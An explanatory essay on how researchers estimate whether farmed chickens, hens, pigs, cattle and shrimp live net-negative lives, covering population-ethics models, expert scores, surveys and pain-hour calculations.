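# Do farmed animals live net-negative lives? How researchers have tried to estimate it

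## What a net-negative life is, and what depends on it

A life is net-negative when it contains more bad than good for the one who lives it. Whether farmed animals live such lives is an old question in ethics, which economists, philosophers and animal-welfare researchers have recently tried to answer with numbers. The answer matters most for choices that change how many animals exist. If a chicken's life is bad for the chicken, raising one more adds something bad to the world, apart from any effects of farming on the climate or people. If the life is good for the chicken, then on some moral views its existence counts in favour of producing the meat. The economists Espinosa and Treich (2021), in *Animal welfare*, built a small model in which a society that comes to care more about animals should eat less meat if farmed animals' lives are net-negative, and more if their lives are net-positive.

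People kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food, according to United Nations figures cited in *Fairness Judgments About Animals* (Espinosa and Treich, 2025). Most are chickens. Farmers raise broilers for meat and usually kill them at six to seven weeks. Laying hens live much longer, in cages or cage-free barns. Breeders produce the broilers and hens, and pig and cattle farms have breeders too. Farmers typically slaughter pigs at around six months. Cattle include beef and dairy animals, and their conditions range from open pasture to full-time housing. Farmed shrimp live for a few months in ponds or tanks, and it is less certain that they feel anything.

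### The neutral point

An animal's welfare level is how well or badly its life is going for it, at a given time or on average. The neutral point, set at zero, is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the animal. A life is net-negative if the animal's total welfare over its lifetime is below zero, and worth living if the total is above zero.

Plenty of useful work on animal welfare can be done without knowing where the neutral point lies. Moving a caged hen into a barn improves her life by the same amount wherever that point is. But the value of hatching one more hen depends on whether her life falls above or below it. The philosopher Campbell Brown argues more generally in *Better than nothing* (2023) that without a neutral point, there is no fact about which of two populations of different sizes has the greater total welfare. Animal scientists mostly compare housing systems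 and, as Espinosa and Treich note, usually do not try to measure whether a life is worth living.

Espinosa and Treich take two readings of "a life worth living" from an earlier manuscript of Brown's, and each sets a zero point between net-positive and net-negative lives. On the first, the life contains more pleasure than pain. On the second, it is better than an empty life, such as one spent entirely in a coma, with neither pleasure nor pain. The two readings often agree, but they can give different answers if pain counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure. In Brown's example pain counts double, so a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worth 12 − 16 = −4. That life contains more pleasure than pain but is still worse than an empty one. Knowing that a life contains more pleasure than pain is therefore not enough to tell whether it is better than an empty one, unless we also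 know how much pleasure makes up for a given pain. For an animal with many hours of mild contentment and a few of agony, that exchange rate alone could determine whether its life is net-negative.

Both readings are easiest to apply under hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, because animals can plausibly have both kinds of experience and a hedonist has nothing else to add up. Other theories make the total harder to calculate. If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, there may be no separate goods and bads to add, because how much one wants one thing can depend on how much one has of another. If welfare consists in a list of goods such as health, companionship and freedom of movement, someone has to weigh them against each other on the animal's behalf. *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, from Rethink Priorities,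 a research group that compares charitable causes, argues that pleasures and pains make up a lot of welfare even if they are not all of it. That is a reasonable defence of hedonism as a working assumption for comparing how intensely different species can feel. It is less helpful for deciding whether a life is net-negative, because when the hedonist's total is close to zero, a modest good or bad of some other kind could change the answer.

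If being alive is good in itself, apart from what happens in the life, then adding up pleasures and pains underestimates the value of every life. Lee argues against this idea in *The Neutrality of Life*, on the grounds that every version of it implies either that a very long life with nothing good in it is better than a good human life, or that a very short life of pure suffering is worth living. It would be odd to believe the latter about a broiler chick that dies of disease in its first week.

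Another reading compares the life with never having existed, and Espinosa and Treich's model treats nonexistence as zero. Brown doubts that this comparison makes sense, because asking which of two worlds is better for a hen means comparing her life in one with her life in the other, and in one of them she has no life. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, report a related objection, that an animal can experience a neutral state but not nonexistence. Someone who accepts these objections can still ask whether the bad in a hen's life outweighs the good, but can't simply infer from "her life is bad" that "it would have been better for her not to hatch".

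### Sign, size and number

Arguments about farmed animals often run together three questions: whether a life's welfare is above or below zero, how large it is compared with a human's, and how many such lives there are. Writing the total as a product keeps them apart:

total welfare = number of animals × years lived × welfare range × average position in the range

The welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare an animal can have at a given moment, usually expressed as a fraction of the human range. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* suggests that a pig's range runs from a botched slaughter to full health on a farm sanctuary. The last factor, and the only one of the four that can be negative, is the animal's average welfare level, measured from the neutral point as a share of its range.

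Two hypothetical hens have welfare that can run from −5 to +5, on a scale where a human's runs from −50 to +50. Both have a welfare range of 10, a tenth of the human one. The first lives in a small flock with room to forage and averages +1. The second lives in a crowded cage and averages −2. After a year their totals are +1 and −2, so the first has had a year worth living and the second has not, although their capacities are identical. If new evidence showed that hens feel only half as intensely as assumed, the totals would shrink to +0.5 and −1, but their signs would not change. A thousand caged hens would total −2,000 on the original scale, which is a much bigger problem than one hen, but the number of hens does not affect the sign.

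The size of a welfare range doesn't show where zero falls within it. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* gives the example of a chicken whose welfare can run from −9 to 1. Its range is 10, but it can suffer nine times as much as it can flourish. Estimates of welfare ranges therefore bear on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's, and only indirectly on whether a given chicken is suffering on balance.

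The moral weight is a separate number that is easily confused with the range. Espinosa and Treich's 2025 paper treats the range, which it calls "utility potential", as an empirical matter of how much an animal can feel, and the moral weight as a choice about how much a given amount of animal welfare should count in public decisions. A positive moral weight cannot change the sign either. A larger weight makes a loss larger, so the effect of taking animals more seriously depends on the sign.

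### What the sign changes: a model of meat

Whether a life is net-negative matters most clearly on the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of welfare. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* gives the example that 100 individuals at a welfare level of 10 are as good as 200 at a level of 5. On this view, adding a life with welfare above zero makes an outcome better, other things equal, and adding one below zero makes it worse.

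Meat-eaters have long used an argument that follows from applying the total view to farming. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen put it this way: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Henry Salt attacked this reasoning in 1914 as the "logic of the larder". Espinosa and Treich's model, which simplifies one that the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson published in 1992, shows what must be true for the argument to work.

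A planner chooses two things: *n*, the number of animals eaten per person, and *c*, the amount spent on each animal's living conditions. People get a benefit *u*ₕ(*n*) from the meat and pay *cn* for it. Each animal has welfare *u*ₐ(*c*), which rises with spending. The planner gives animal welfare a weight *a* between 0 (ignore it) and 1 (count it fully), and maximises

[*u*ₕ(*n*) − *cn*] + *a* × *n* × *u*ₐ(*c*)

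The planner spends on each animal until the last unit of money buys one unit of weighted animal welfare, so a higher weight always means better conditions. The planner also adds animals until the benefit people get from one more equals its net cost, *c* − *a* × *u*ₐ(*c*), which is the cost of raising the animal minus the weighted value of its life. Raising the weight slightly increases spending on conditions, but this has no first-order effect on the net cost because spending was already at its best level. The higher weight therefore lowers the net cost if the animal's welfare is positive and raises it if the animal's welfare is negative. Since the planner wants more animals when the net cost falls and fewer when it rises, giving animals more weight raises the best amount of meat if and only if their welfare is positive.

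Espinosa and Treich give an example in which both functions are logarithmic, with *u*ₕ(*n*) = 1 + log *n* and *u*ₐ(*c*) = 1 + log *c*. In arbitrary units, the best spending then equals the weight, *c* = *a*, and the best number of animals is *n* = 1/(−*a* log *a*).

| Weight *a* | Spending per animal | Animal's welfare | Net cost of one more animal | Best number of animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
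| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.61 | 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.49 | 0.60 − 0.29 = 0.31 | 3.3 |

As the planner gives animal welfare more weight, meat consumption first falls and then rises. At a weight of 0.2 the animals have bad lives, so caring a little more about them means eating fewer. It also means giving them better conditions, so their welfare improves as the weight rises. Their welfare reaches zero at a weight of 1/*e*, about 0.37, where consumption is lowest. Above that weight the animals have good lives, which is a reason to raise more of them. The planner chooses about as much meat at 0.6 as at 0.2, but with much better lives for the animals. The improvement makes people worse off, and human welfare in the example falls from about 1.5 to 0.2 as the weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6.

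At a weight of 1, the planner in the example spends 1 on each animal and gets back exactly 1 in animal welfare, so adding another animal causes no net loss and the best number is infinite. Espinosa and Treich see this as a form of Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, the implication of the total view that a big enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. In *Totalism, animals and the repugnant conclusion*, O'Brien considers a version with a vast population of simple animals.

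The "if and only if" is fairly robust, since it does not depend on the logarithms, but the U shape depends on a planner who can improve conditions at will. If conditions are fixed and the animals' lives are bad, every increase in the weight calls for less meat. A supermarket shopper is closer to that case. The logarithm also rules out veganism by making the first morsel of meat infinitely valuable; with other functions, eating no animals can be best. Finally, actual farms sell in markets where no planner sets prices. In Espinosa and Treich (2024), *Animal welfare as a public good*, consumers care about animals but buy in a market, which results in conditions that are too poor and, where the lives are not worth living, too many animals.

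In the same model, the effect of raising more animals depends partly on whether their lives are good or bad. A pig yields far more meat than a chicken, so replacing pork with chicken means raising many more animals for the same amount of meat. If cost and taste are equal, the switch has the same effect as giving more weight to animals. It strengthens the case for spending on their living conditions and, if their lives are bad, lowers the best amount of meat.

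Some published policy models assume whether farmed animals' welfare is positive or negative, which is a little alarming given how much depends on it. Dusel and Wieck reviewed 73 publications and found two studies that allow only negative welfare, partly because their authors find that realistic and partly to avoid the conclusion that farming should expand. Another study allows only zero or positive welfare, on the ethical ground that losing its life is generally not in an animal's interest. Espinosa and Treich instead surveyed people in France about the lives of broilers.

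### Who need not accept this frame

Some people, such as the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan, think killing an animal for food wrongs it however well it has lived. Espinosa and Treich suggest that their model can accommodate this view by assigning an enormously negative welfare to any animal raised for slaughter, so that the best amount of meat is always zero. This gives Regan's conclusion but misdescribes his reason, because a right not to be killed limits what others may do to a hen even if she enjoys her life. For someone who holds this view, evidence that broilers live well would not make broiler farming acceptable, though evidence that they live badly would add to the case against it.

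Others see no value in adding happy lives. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) examines how hard it is to fit that intuition into a coherent theory. Applied to farms, the intuition blocks the logic of the larder, because a contented pig's existence no longer counts in favour of farming pigs. But if existence and nonexistence cannot be compared, there is also nothing wrong with breeding an animal into torment, and few people accept that. Many prefer an asymmetric view, on which a net-negative life is a reason not to breed an animal but a net-positive life is no reason to breed it.

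The French public does not seem to share the asymmetry. In Espinosa and Treich's 2025 survey of 1,526 people, 81.3% supported bringing an animal with a very good life into existence, and 77.4% supported avoiding the conception of one with an equally bad life.

On critical-level theories, adding a life improves the outcome only if the life's welfare exceeds some bar, which can be higher than zero. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga stress in *The structure of critical sets* that this bar need not coincide with the neutral point. An animal with a lifetime total of +2 has a life worth living, but if the bar is 3, adding the animal makes the world worse by 1. A drawback of this view is that creating a few tormented animals can come out better than creating a great many with mildly pleasant lives. Espinosa and Treich's result still holds when the bar replaces zero. In the logarithmic example, a bar of 0.5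 moves the turning point from a weight of 0.37 to about 0.61, so eating less remains the right response to caring more over a much wider range of weights. If the bar applies to welfare over a whole lifetime, early slaughter counts heavily against a farm, because a broiler killed at six weeks has had very little time to reach the bar.

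## Scores given by judgement: Norwood and Lusk, and surveys of opinion

The most direct way to estimate whether an animal's life is net-negative is to ask someone who knows farms to score it. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk did this for American farm animals in *Compassion by the Pound* (2011), on a scale from −10 (worst) to 10 (best). Zero is neutral, and a negative score means the animal would be "better off dead". The scores below come from an email exchange with Norwood, which Knutsson (2013) published with his permission. Market animals are those that supply meat, milk or eggs, and farming is conventional unless the row names another system.

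| Product | Breeder | Market animal |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 8 | 6 |
| Chicken meat | −4 | 3 |
| Milk | – | 4 |
| Veal | – | −8 |
| Pork | −7 | −2 |
| Pork, crate-free | −5 | −2 |
| Pork, shelter and pasture | 4 | 4 |
| Eggs, caged hens | 3 | −8 |
| Eggs, cage-free hens | 3 | 2 |

The +3 for broilers matters most, because most farmed land animals are chickens. Norwood thought broilers had lives worth living, although leg problems and confinement left them worse off than beef cattle. Pigs scored lower, and taking sows out of crates raises their score from −7 to −5 but leaves their offspring's at −2. In the blog post *Farewell To Gestation Stalls in Michigan* (2009), Norwood put the cost of a crate ban at about five cents per pound of retail pork. In another post, *Chipotle, more good than bad* (2009), Norwood recalled having worked on several hog farms but never having seen a hog run, play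 in the mud or seem to enjoy its life until visiting a farm that supplied the restaurant chain Chipotle.

### How Norwood made the scores

When Knutsson asked how to interpret the numbers, Norwood replied that they were "little more than judgment calls". He had tried to imagine the emotions an animal feels over its whole life, so conditions that last for most of a life dominated the scores. Crates counted heavily against pork, and severe feed restriction counted heavily against broiler breeders. Slaughter probably had little or no effect, because it is brief and happens once, and because Norwood thought the plants he had visited handled it rather well. He thought every livestock industry transported its animals badly, but transport also took up little of their lives.

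Norwood counted animals that die before slaughter, which lowered the cage-free hens' score relative to the caged hens'. He meant to score the average animal, so that extreme suffering by a few would count, but conceded that he might have ended up closer to the median, which is easier to judge. He also lowered the egg scores because hatcheries kill male chicks, and would have done so even if the chicks felt nothing, so these scores are not purely estimates of how the hens feel. The book's text misprints the score for broiler breeders as −7; Norwood confirmed that the −4 in the table is correct.

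To score a pound of meat, Norwood and Lusk work out how much of each kind of animal it takes to produce it. A pound of chicken takes about 0.26 of a broiler and 0.0018 of a breeder, a ratio of 144 to 1. Leaving aside how the market responds to one shopper's choice, the pound scores

0.26 × 3 + 0.0018 × (−4) ≈ 0.77

This counts one breeder as one life, like one broiler, although breeders live much longer. Weighting by time gives them more influence. If a breeder lives ten times as long as a broiler, breeders live about 7% as many animal-years as broilers do, and the average score is

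(1 × 3 + 0.07 × (−4)) / 1.07 ≈ 2.5

With the misprinted −7, the average would be 2.3. With −4, breeders would have to account for about 43% of all the animal-years before the average fell to zero. Simply averaging 3 and −4 gives −0.5, which wrongly suggests that Norwood's scores make chicken production bad for chickens overall. Broilers account for most of the animal-years, so their score determines whether the overall average is positive.

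### Slaughter and length of life

In *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, a review of a draft of the book, Tomasik (2009) calls Norwood's scores "far too optimistic", partly because of slaughter. Tomasik would not want even a mildly pleasant life of 45 days if it ended in slaughter, probably not even with electrical stunning and definitely not if the stunning failed. Picturing a typical moment in a broiler's life and multiplying it by 42 days leaves out slaughter, which takes up a larger share of such a short life than it would of a longer one.

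How much this matters depends on how bad the end can be. Suppose transport and slaughter take up the last day of a broiler's 42-day life. If that day scores −10, the bottom of Norwood's scale, the broiler's average falls only from 3 to 2.7. By that measure, Norwood is right that slaughter hardly counts. But the scale describes whole lives, and an hour of agony could be much worse than an average hour of the worst life on it. The last day would have to score −123 to cancel the other 41. Tomasik's preference makes sense only if a day can be roughly that bad, and Norwood has to assume it can't in order to neglect slaughter. They disagree mainly about how much mild contentment makes up for brief, intense pain, which farm visits can't settle.

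Knutsson asked whether a broiler would score lower than 3 if it lived for 10 to 20 months but went through transport and slaughter every month or two, each time starting again as a healthy chick. Norwood answered that he had taken account of how often animals are transported relative to their lifespan, but couldn't say how much this had affected the scores. He did not say whether he had also taken account of slaughter.

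Tomasik also found it unclear how lifespan enters the scores, since a beef animal lives for about 402 days and a broiler for 42, yet the beef animal scores only twice as high. Norwood replied that he had tried adjusting for length of life but dropped the adjustment as too ambiguous. The scores are therefore best read as average welfare levels. Multiplied by lifespan, they give the broiler 42 × 3 = 126 point-days and the beef animal 402 × 6 = 2,412, about 19 times as many. Both totals are above zero, but anyone adding up welfare across species has to include lifespan. Researchers at the University of Cambridge included it when they scored 74 British pig farming systems, combining quality of life with length of life per unit of production.

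Bob Fischer, a philosopher who has worked on welfare ranges at Rethink Priorities, regards Norwood and Lusk's scores as the closest thing to a set of average welfare levels for farmed animals, but he tends to think they are too high. If they are three points too high, broilers would score zero and cage-free hens below zero, while pigs and caged hens would still be negative, only lower. Because Norwood's critics think he was too generous, his low scores for pigs and caged hens are better evidence than his high score for broilers.

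### A survey about broilers

One economist's judgement is weak evidence about whether billions of lives are worth living. Espinosa and Treich, whose model of meat consumption depends on this question, surveyed 223 people in France in spring 2019. Respondents read descriptions of seven ways to raise a broiler and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that such a life is worth living. They were told to take the bird's point of view and consider whether it would be preferable for the bird to be born than not. They could ask themselves whether its good experiences outweighed its bad ones. The table gives the percentage in each group who tended to agree or strongly agreed.

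| Scenario | Farm-animal experts (19) | Students (122) | Animal-ethics experts (20) | Animal activists (62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20 birds per m², no natural light, slaughter at 40 days without stunning | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. 14 per m², natural light, perches, slaughter at 40 days with stunning | 10.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. As 2, but slaughter at 60 days after a shorter journey | 15.8 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
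| 4. 8 per m², outdoor access, slaughter at 80 days | 63.2 | 24.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 5. Free-range, over 1,000 birds, slaughter at 80 days | 73.7 | 52.5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 6. Free-range, about 10 birds, slaughter on the farm at 200 days | 78.9 | 84.4 | 50 | 16.1 |
| 7. As 6, but natural death at six years | 73.7 | 92.6 | 75 | 71 |

A majority of the farm-animal experts first call the life worth living in scenario 4, where agreement rises from 15.8% to 63.2%. A majority of students first agree in scenario 5, and a majority of activists only in scenario 7. The ethics experts split evenly over scenario 6 and first reach a majority in scenario 7.

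The farm-animal experts know most about conditions on farms and the physiology of the birds. But as Espinosa and Treich point out, they typically work directly or indirectly for the industry, and believing that broilers live well may make that work more comfortable. People who already believed this may also have been readier to enter the field. The students' ratings give some support to the suspicion that such interests affect judgement. Students who ate white meat at least a few times a week rated the middle scenarios higher than those who ate it less often, by 0.67 points in scenario 4 and 0.74 in scenario 5, but the two groups hardly differed on the extreme scenarios, 1 and 7. That pattern fits motivated reasoning, which has the most effect where the answer is unclear, but it also fits people eating less chicken because they think chickens suffer. Espinosa and Treich cite laboratory studies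 in which merely offering people meat changed their beliefs about animals, so eating meat probably has at least some influence on those beliefs.

The other groups have commitments too. Activists' agreement rises from 16% in scenario 6 to 71% in scenario 7, where the only change is that the bird dies naturally at six years instead of being slaughtered at 200 days. The extra years may explain some of the rise, but some activists were probably judging the killing as well as the life, since even someone who thinks the bird enjoyed its 200 days could naturally object to killing it.

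The samples are also small. Only 19 of the 129 farm-animal experts whom Espinosa and Treich contacted replied, compared with 20 of 28 ethics experts. Even if those 19 were typical, the 63% observed among them is compatible with roughly 40% to 80% among similar experts. The activists came from one organisation's Facebook page.

The groups' agreement about scenarios 1 to 3 is more informative than their dispute over the middle ones. The experts with the most knowledge, and arguably the most reason to say yes, mostly did not say yes to intensive farming. Only 2 of the 19 agreed in scenario 2, which resembles conventional American production in its age at slaughter. This makes Norwood's +3 look high, but it doesn't show that the experts judged the lives net-negative, because those who did not agree include people who answered "neither agree nor disagree". Respondents also judged from a short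 list of conditions that left out lameness, disease and breed.

### Asking what a vet would do

In November 2024 Rethink Priorities proposed applying vets' euthanasia guidelines for companion animals to chickens at each stage of life on a farm. Vets regularly judge whether an animal's remaining life is worth continuing, while few people have any practice in judging whether a chicken should have been born. If a vet following the guidelines would recommend euthanasia at some stage, that suggests the chicken's life is no longer worth living then. If such stages make up most of the life, that is some evidence that the whole life is net-negative.

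One objection is that a "yes" on this test would be strong evidence of a net-negative life, but a "no" would be only weak evidence against one. Vets presumably recommend euthanasia only when they expect an animal's future to be bad, and owners often prefer to keep a pet whose life is slightly worse than nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that vets would recommend euthanasia for 40% of animals with net-negative futures and 2% of the others. Someone who initially thinks a net-negative future is 50% likely should move to about 95% after a "yes", but only down to 38% after a "no".

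Another problem is that a vet who sees a healthy hen suffering in a cage would advise taking her out of it, so the test has to stipulate that her conditions can't change. Gaverick Matheny made that stipulation in a 2003 argument that Espinosa and Treich quote. He wrote that if a dog or cat had no choice but to live as factory-farmed animals do, most of us would think euthanasia humane, so it would be better if animals in those conditions did not exist. The Rethink Priorities project would use professional guidelines instead of his guess about what people would think, but it appears to have published no results so far.

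### A scale with no neutral point

*Is a life worth living a concept worth having* argues that the concept of a life worth living could help regulators set standards for farms because it is easy to understand and bears directly on decisions, though it is potentially complex and subjective. A new method for British policy does not use the concept. In *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (Bennett, Balcombe and Maggs, 2025), a University of Reading team funded by the UK's environment and food department had 13 animal scientists score farming systems from 0 (extreme suffering) to 100 (the highest achievable welfare).

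The procedure is far more careful than Norwood's. Each scientist scores 12 criteria, such as access to water. The scores cover the animal's mental states and its whole life from birth to slaughter. The panel then sees everyone's anonymised scores, discusses them and scores again. A formula combines the criteria into one number. Its weights come from the panel's answers to questions such as what the overall score for feeding should be if food scores 70 and water 30. These answers gave low scores more weight than high ones, so plentiful food does not fully make up for a shortage of water.

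Hens scored 32 in colony cages, 44 in barns and 51 in free-range systems. Under current British production, broilers scored 39, indoor pigs 27, dairy cattle 43, sheep 53 and beef cattle 58.5. The order is broadly similar to Norwood's, with beef cattle at the top and caged hens and indoor pigs near the bottom, but the gaps between scores differ a lot. Moving hens from cages to a cage-free barn covers half of Norwood's scale but only 12% of the Reading scale, partly because British colony cages are larger and better furnished than the conventional American cages that Norwood scored.

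Bennett and colleagues define the two ends of their scale but mark no neutral point between them, and they did not need one to put a price on improvements. From a survey of about 3,000 food shoppers, they estimated that British households would together pay £315 million a year to move the remaining caged hens into barns. But a government could not use the method to work out whether it would be better for the country to raise fewer broilers.

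The neutral point is 50 only if extreme suffering is exactly as far below zero as the best achievable life is above it, and that isn't safe to assume either. A neutral point of 50 would make the lives of broilers, indoor pigs, dairy cattle and hens in cages or barns net-negative, and those of free-range hens, sheep and beef cattle net-positive. If the neutral point were 25, every system the panel scored would offer a life worth living, but if it were 90, as for the chicken whose welfare runs from −9 to 1, none of them would.

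## Totals built from time spent in pain

Most of the assessments that inspectors and researchers use on farms only rank conditions, so they are even further than the Reading scores from showing whether a life is net-negative. In the Five Domains framework, assessors grade an animal's nutrition, environment, health and behaviour, usually from A to E, and use these grades to judge its mental state. Welfare Quality, a European protocol, gives scores out of 100 under similar headings. But a feeding score of 100 does not mean that feeding is five times as good as it is at 20, and a high score under one heading does not offset a low one under another.

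Ranks like these can't be added up into a lifetime total. Suppose an animal spends 300 days of a year at grade B and 65 at grade E. If the grades run evenly from +2 for A to −2 for E, the year totals 300 − 130 = +170. If E is worth −10 instead, the grades keep the same order but the total falls to −350. *Welfare assessment of laying hens in furnished cages and non-cage systems* is typical of such assessments. It found that hens outside cages had stronger bones and less fear, while hens in furnished cages (which have a nest and perches) had fewer fractures and lower mortality. The overall scores did not differ significantly, but that doesn't show whether both systems are good for hens or both are terrible.

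### How the Welfare Footprint method works

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that measures the welfare effects of animal farming, estimates how many hours an animal spends in pain instead of grading its conditions. "Pain" here covers any unpleasant experience, including fear, hunger and frustration. The Institute sorts it into four grades according to how much it disrupts the animal's life:

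- *Annoying* pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time and can still enjoy things.
- *Hurtful* pain is hard to ignore. The animal still eats and forages, but probably less than it otherwise would, and it gives up extras such as play or dustbathing.
- *Disabling* pain is continuously distressing and rules out any enjoyment.
- *Excruciating* pain is "not normally tolerated even if only for a few seconds". Scalding is an example.

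Researchers list the main harms in a farming system and divide each into stages, such as the days just after a fracture and the weeks of healing. From the veterinary literature, they estimate how long each stage lasts and what share of it the animal spends in each grade of pain. They then multiply the hours in each grade by the share of animals affected. A caged hen that fractures her keel (breastbone) spends about 159 hours in disabling pain as a result. About 40% of caged hens have such fractures, so the average across all caged hens is about 63 hours. Every input has a range, and a computer draws from these ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

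The Institute deliberately reports only the hours spent in each grade of pain. It does not say how bad an hour of annoying pain is, or how many such hours are as bad as one hour of disabling pain. The hours are enough to show that a reform helps if it reduces the time spent in every grade, but they do not give a total for a life.

### Hours for broilers and hens

*The Better Chicken Commitment*, from the Welfare Footprint Institute, compares conventional broilers, which reach 2.5 kg in 42 days, with slower-growing birds, which take about 56. It reports that the slower-growing birds suffer less in total despite living two weeks longer, because fast growth causes most of the harm and slower growth also delays its onset. It estimates that switching to slower-growing birds prevents at least 33 hours of disabling pain, 79 hours of hurtful pain and 25 seconds of excruciating pain per bird. The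 range for hurtful pain runs from 99 hours more to 260 hours less, so the evidence that the switch reduces it is much weaker.

The broiler figures in the table follow from these reductions and the percentages the Institute gives with them. All figures are for the average animal, over as much of its life as the Institute counted.

| Grade | Conventional broiler | Slower-growing broiler | Caged hen | Cage-free hen |
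|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | – | – | 6,667 hours | 2,022 hours |
| Hurtful | 329 hours | 250 hours | 4,052 hours | 1,740 hours |
| Disabling | 50 hours | 17 hours | 431 hours | 156 hours |
| Excruciating | 32 seconds | 7 seconds | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

According to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*, the slower-growing birds spend slightly more time in annoying pain, probably because they live longer. For hens, the forum post *Welfare Footprint Project* gives the differences between the two systems as 275 hours of disabling pain, 2,313 of hurtful pain and 4,645 of annoying pain.

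Frustration accounts for more of the caged hen's pain than injury does. The Institute attributes 324 of her 431 hours of disabling pain to having nowhere to build a nest, and 2,240 of her hours of hurtful pain to being unable to forage and explore. Someone who doubts that a hen without a nest suffers as badly as one with a fresh fracture will doubt much of the total.

In August 2025 the Institute and two partners published a commentary in *Nature Food* on the European Chicken Commitment, a pledge by food companies to use slower-growing breeds and improve conditions. According to Sentient Media, they estimated that switching breeds would prevent 15 to 100 hours of intense pain per bird for about $1 more per kilogram of meat. The Stockholm Environment Institute, one of the partners, summarises the benefit as at least 33 hours.

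Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* tested how far the hours depend on who estimates them by asking three animal welfare scientists to redo four of the Institute's chicken estimates from the same references. Their ranges mostly overlapped by less than half, which suggests that individual estimates are more precise than the evidence allows. The scientists agreed less about the severity of chronic problems, which account for most of the hours, than about the severity of sudden injuries. The Institute's own figures were generally on the low side. Its low estimate for heat stress in slower-growing birds might reflect a bias towards reform, or just the same caution as its other low estimates.

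The Institute describes its estimates of hours in pain as minimums. It left out many diseases, and for hens it counted only the laying phase and the journey to slaughter. These omissions are a sensible way to avoid overstating the benefits of a reform, but they also make the animals' lives look better than they are, which matters when asking whether those lives are worth living.

### Grilo's calculation

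To turn hours of pain into a total, a researcher has to choose pain weights. A pain weight is how bad an hour of one grade of pain is, compared with how good an hour of healthy life is. Vasco Grilo, who compares the cost-effectiveness of charities, did this in *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* (2024). Grilo measures welfare in animal quality-adjusted life years (AQALYs). One AQALY is the welfare in one year of a fully healthy, very happy life for an animal of a given species, so a chicken's AQALY and a shrimp's are not directly comparable.

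Grilo assumes that animals sleep for eight hours a day and that sleep is worth nothing either way. Waking time free of hurtful, disabling and excruciating pain counts as pleasant, and an hour of it is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. If *T* is waking time, *A*, *H*, *D* and *E* are the hours in the four grades and *w* stands for their weights, then

welfare = *w*ₕ × (*T* − *H* − *D* − *E*) − (*w*ₐ*A* + *w*ₕ*H* + *w*ᵈ*D* + *w*ₑ*E*)

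Time in annoying pain still counts as pleasant, with a small deduction, because animals in that grade can enjoy things.

Grilo ran the formula with two sets of weights. One set is Grilo's own guesses, and the other is averages based on ranges guessed by Laura Duffy, a former Rethink Priorities researcher. The table also shows how much time in each grade of pain would cancel one day of healthy life.

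| Grade | Grilo's weight | Cancels one healthy day | Duffy-based weight | Cancels one healthy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 0.1 | 10 days | 0.0145 | 69 days |
| Hurtful | 1 | 1 day | 0.164 | 6.1 days |
| Disabling | 10 | 2.4 hours | 5.04 | 4.8 hours |
| Excruciating | 100,000 | 0.86 seconds | 98.6 | 14.6 minutes |

For example, a caged hen is awake for 16 hours a day over 70 weeks (490 days), or 7,840 hours. Subtracting the hours she spends in the three worse grades leaves 3,356 pleasant hours. Multiplying the hours in each grade by that grade's weight converts them into hours of healthy life, which are rounded here.

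| | Hours | With Grilo's weights | With Duffy-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant waking time | 3,356 | +3,356 | +550 |
| Annoying pain | 6,667 | −667 | −97 |
| Hurtful pain | 4,052 | −4,052 | −665 |
| Disabling pain | 431.4 | −4,314 | −2,174 |
| Excruciating pain | 0.05 | −5,000 | −5 |
| **Total** | | **−10,677** | **−2,390** |

A year has 8,766 hours, so with Grilo's weights her life comes to −1.22 AQALYs. Dividing by her lifespan of 1.34 years gives an average welfare level of −0.908 AQALYs per year. With the Duffy-based weights, the average is −0.203. Her life is net-negative under both sets of weights, but for different reasons. Her three minutes of excruciating pain count for more than all 431 hours of disabling pain with Grilo's weights, but barely affect the total with Duffy's.

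The same procedure gives these averages for other animals, in AQALYs per year. The shrimp hours come from Rethink Priorities.

| Animal | Grilo's weights | Duffy-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| Caged hens | −0.908 | −0.203 |
| Cage-free hens | −0.133 | −0.011 |
| Conventional broilers | −1.29 | −0.243 |
| Reformed (slower-growing) broilers | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| Shrimp killed by air asphyxiation | −8.77 | +0.036 |

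Caged hens and conventional broilers come out clearly negative either way. For reformed broilers and shrimp, the sign changes even though the hours are the same. The reformed broiler's +0.004 amounts to less than six hours of healthy life over eight weeks, and with Grilo's weights an extra fifth of a second of excruciating pain would cancel it. Nobody can measure a broiler's pain that precisely, so this result can't be distinguished from zero.

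For shrimp, the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to excruciating pain. With Grilo's weights, killing them by electrical stunning instead of asphyxiation raises their average from −8.77 to −4.19. Each animal gains 1.4 AQALYs, which is more than a year of healthy life for an animal that lives less than four months. With the Duffy-based weights, the average is +0.041 with stunning and +0.036 with asphyxiation. Grilo's summary lists farmed shrimp among the animals with negative lives, but this holds only with Grilo's own weights.

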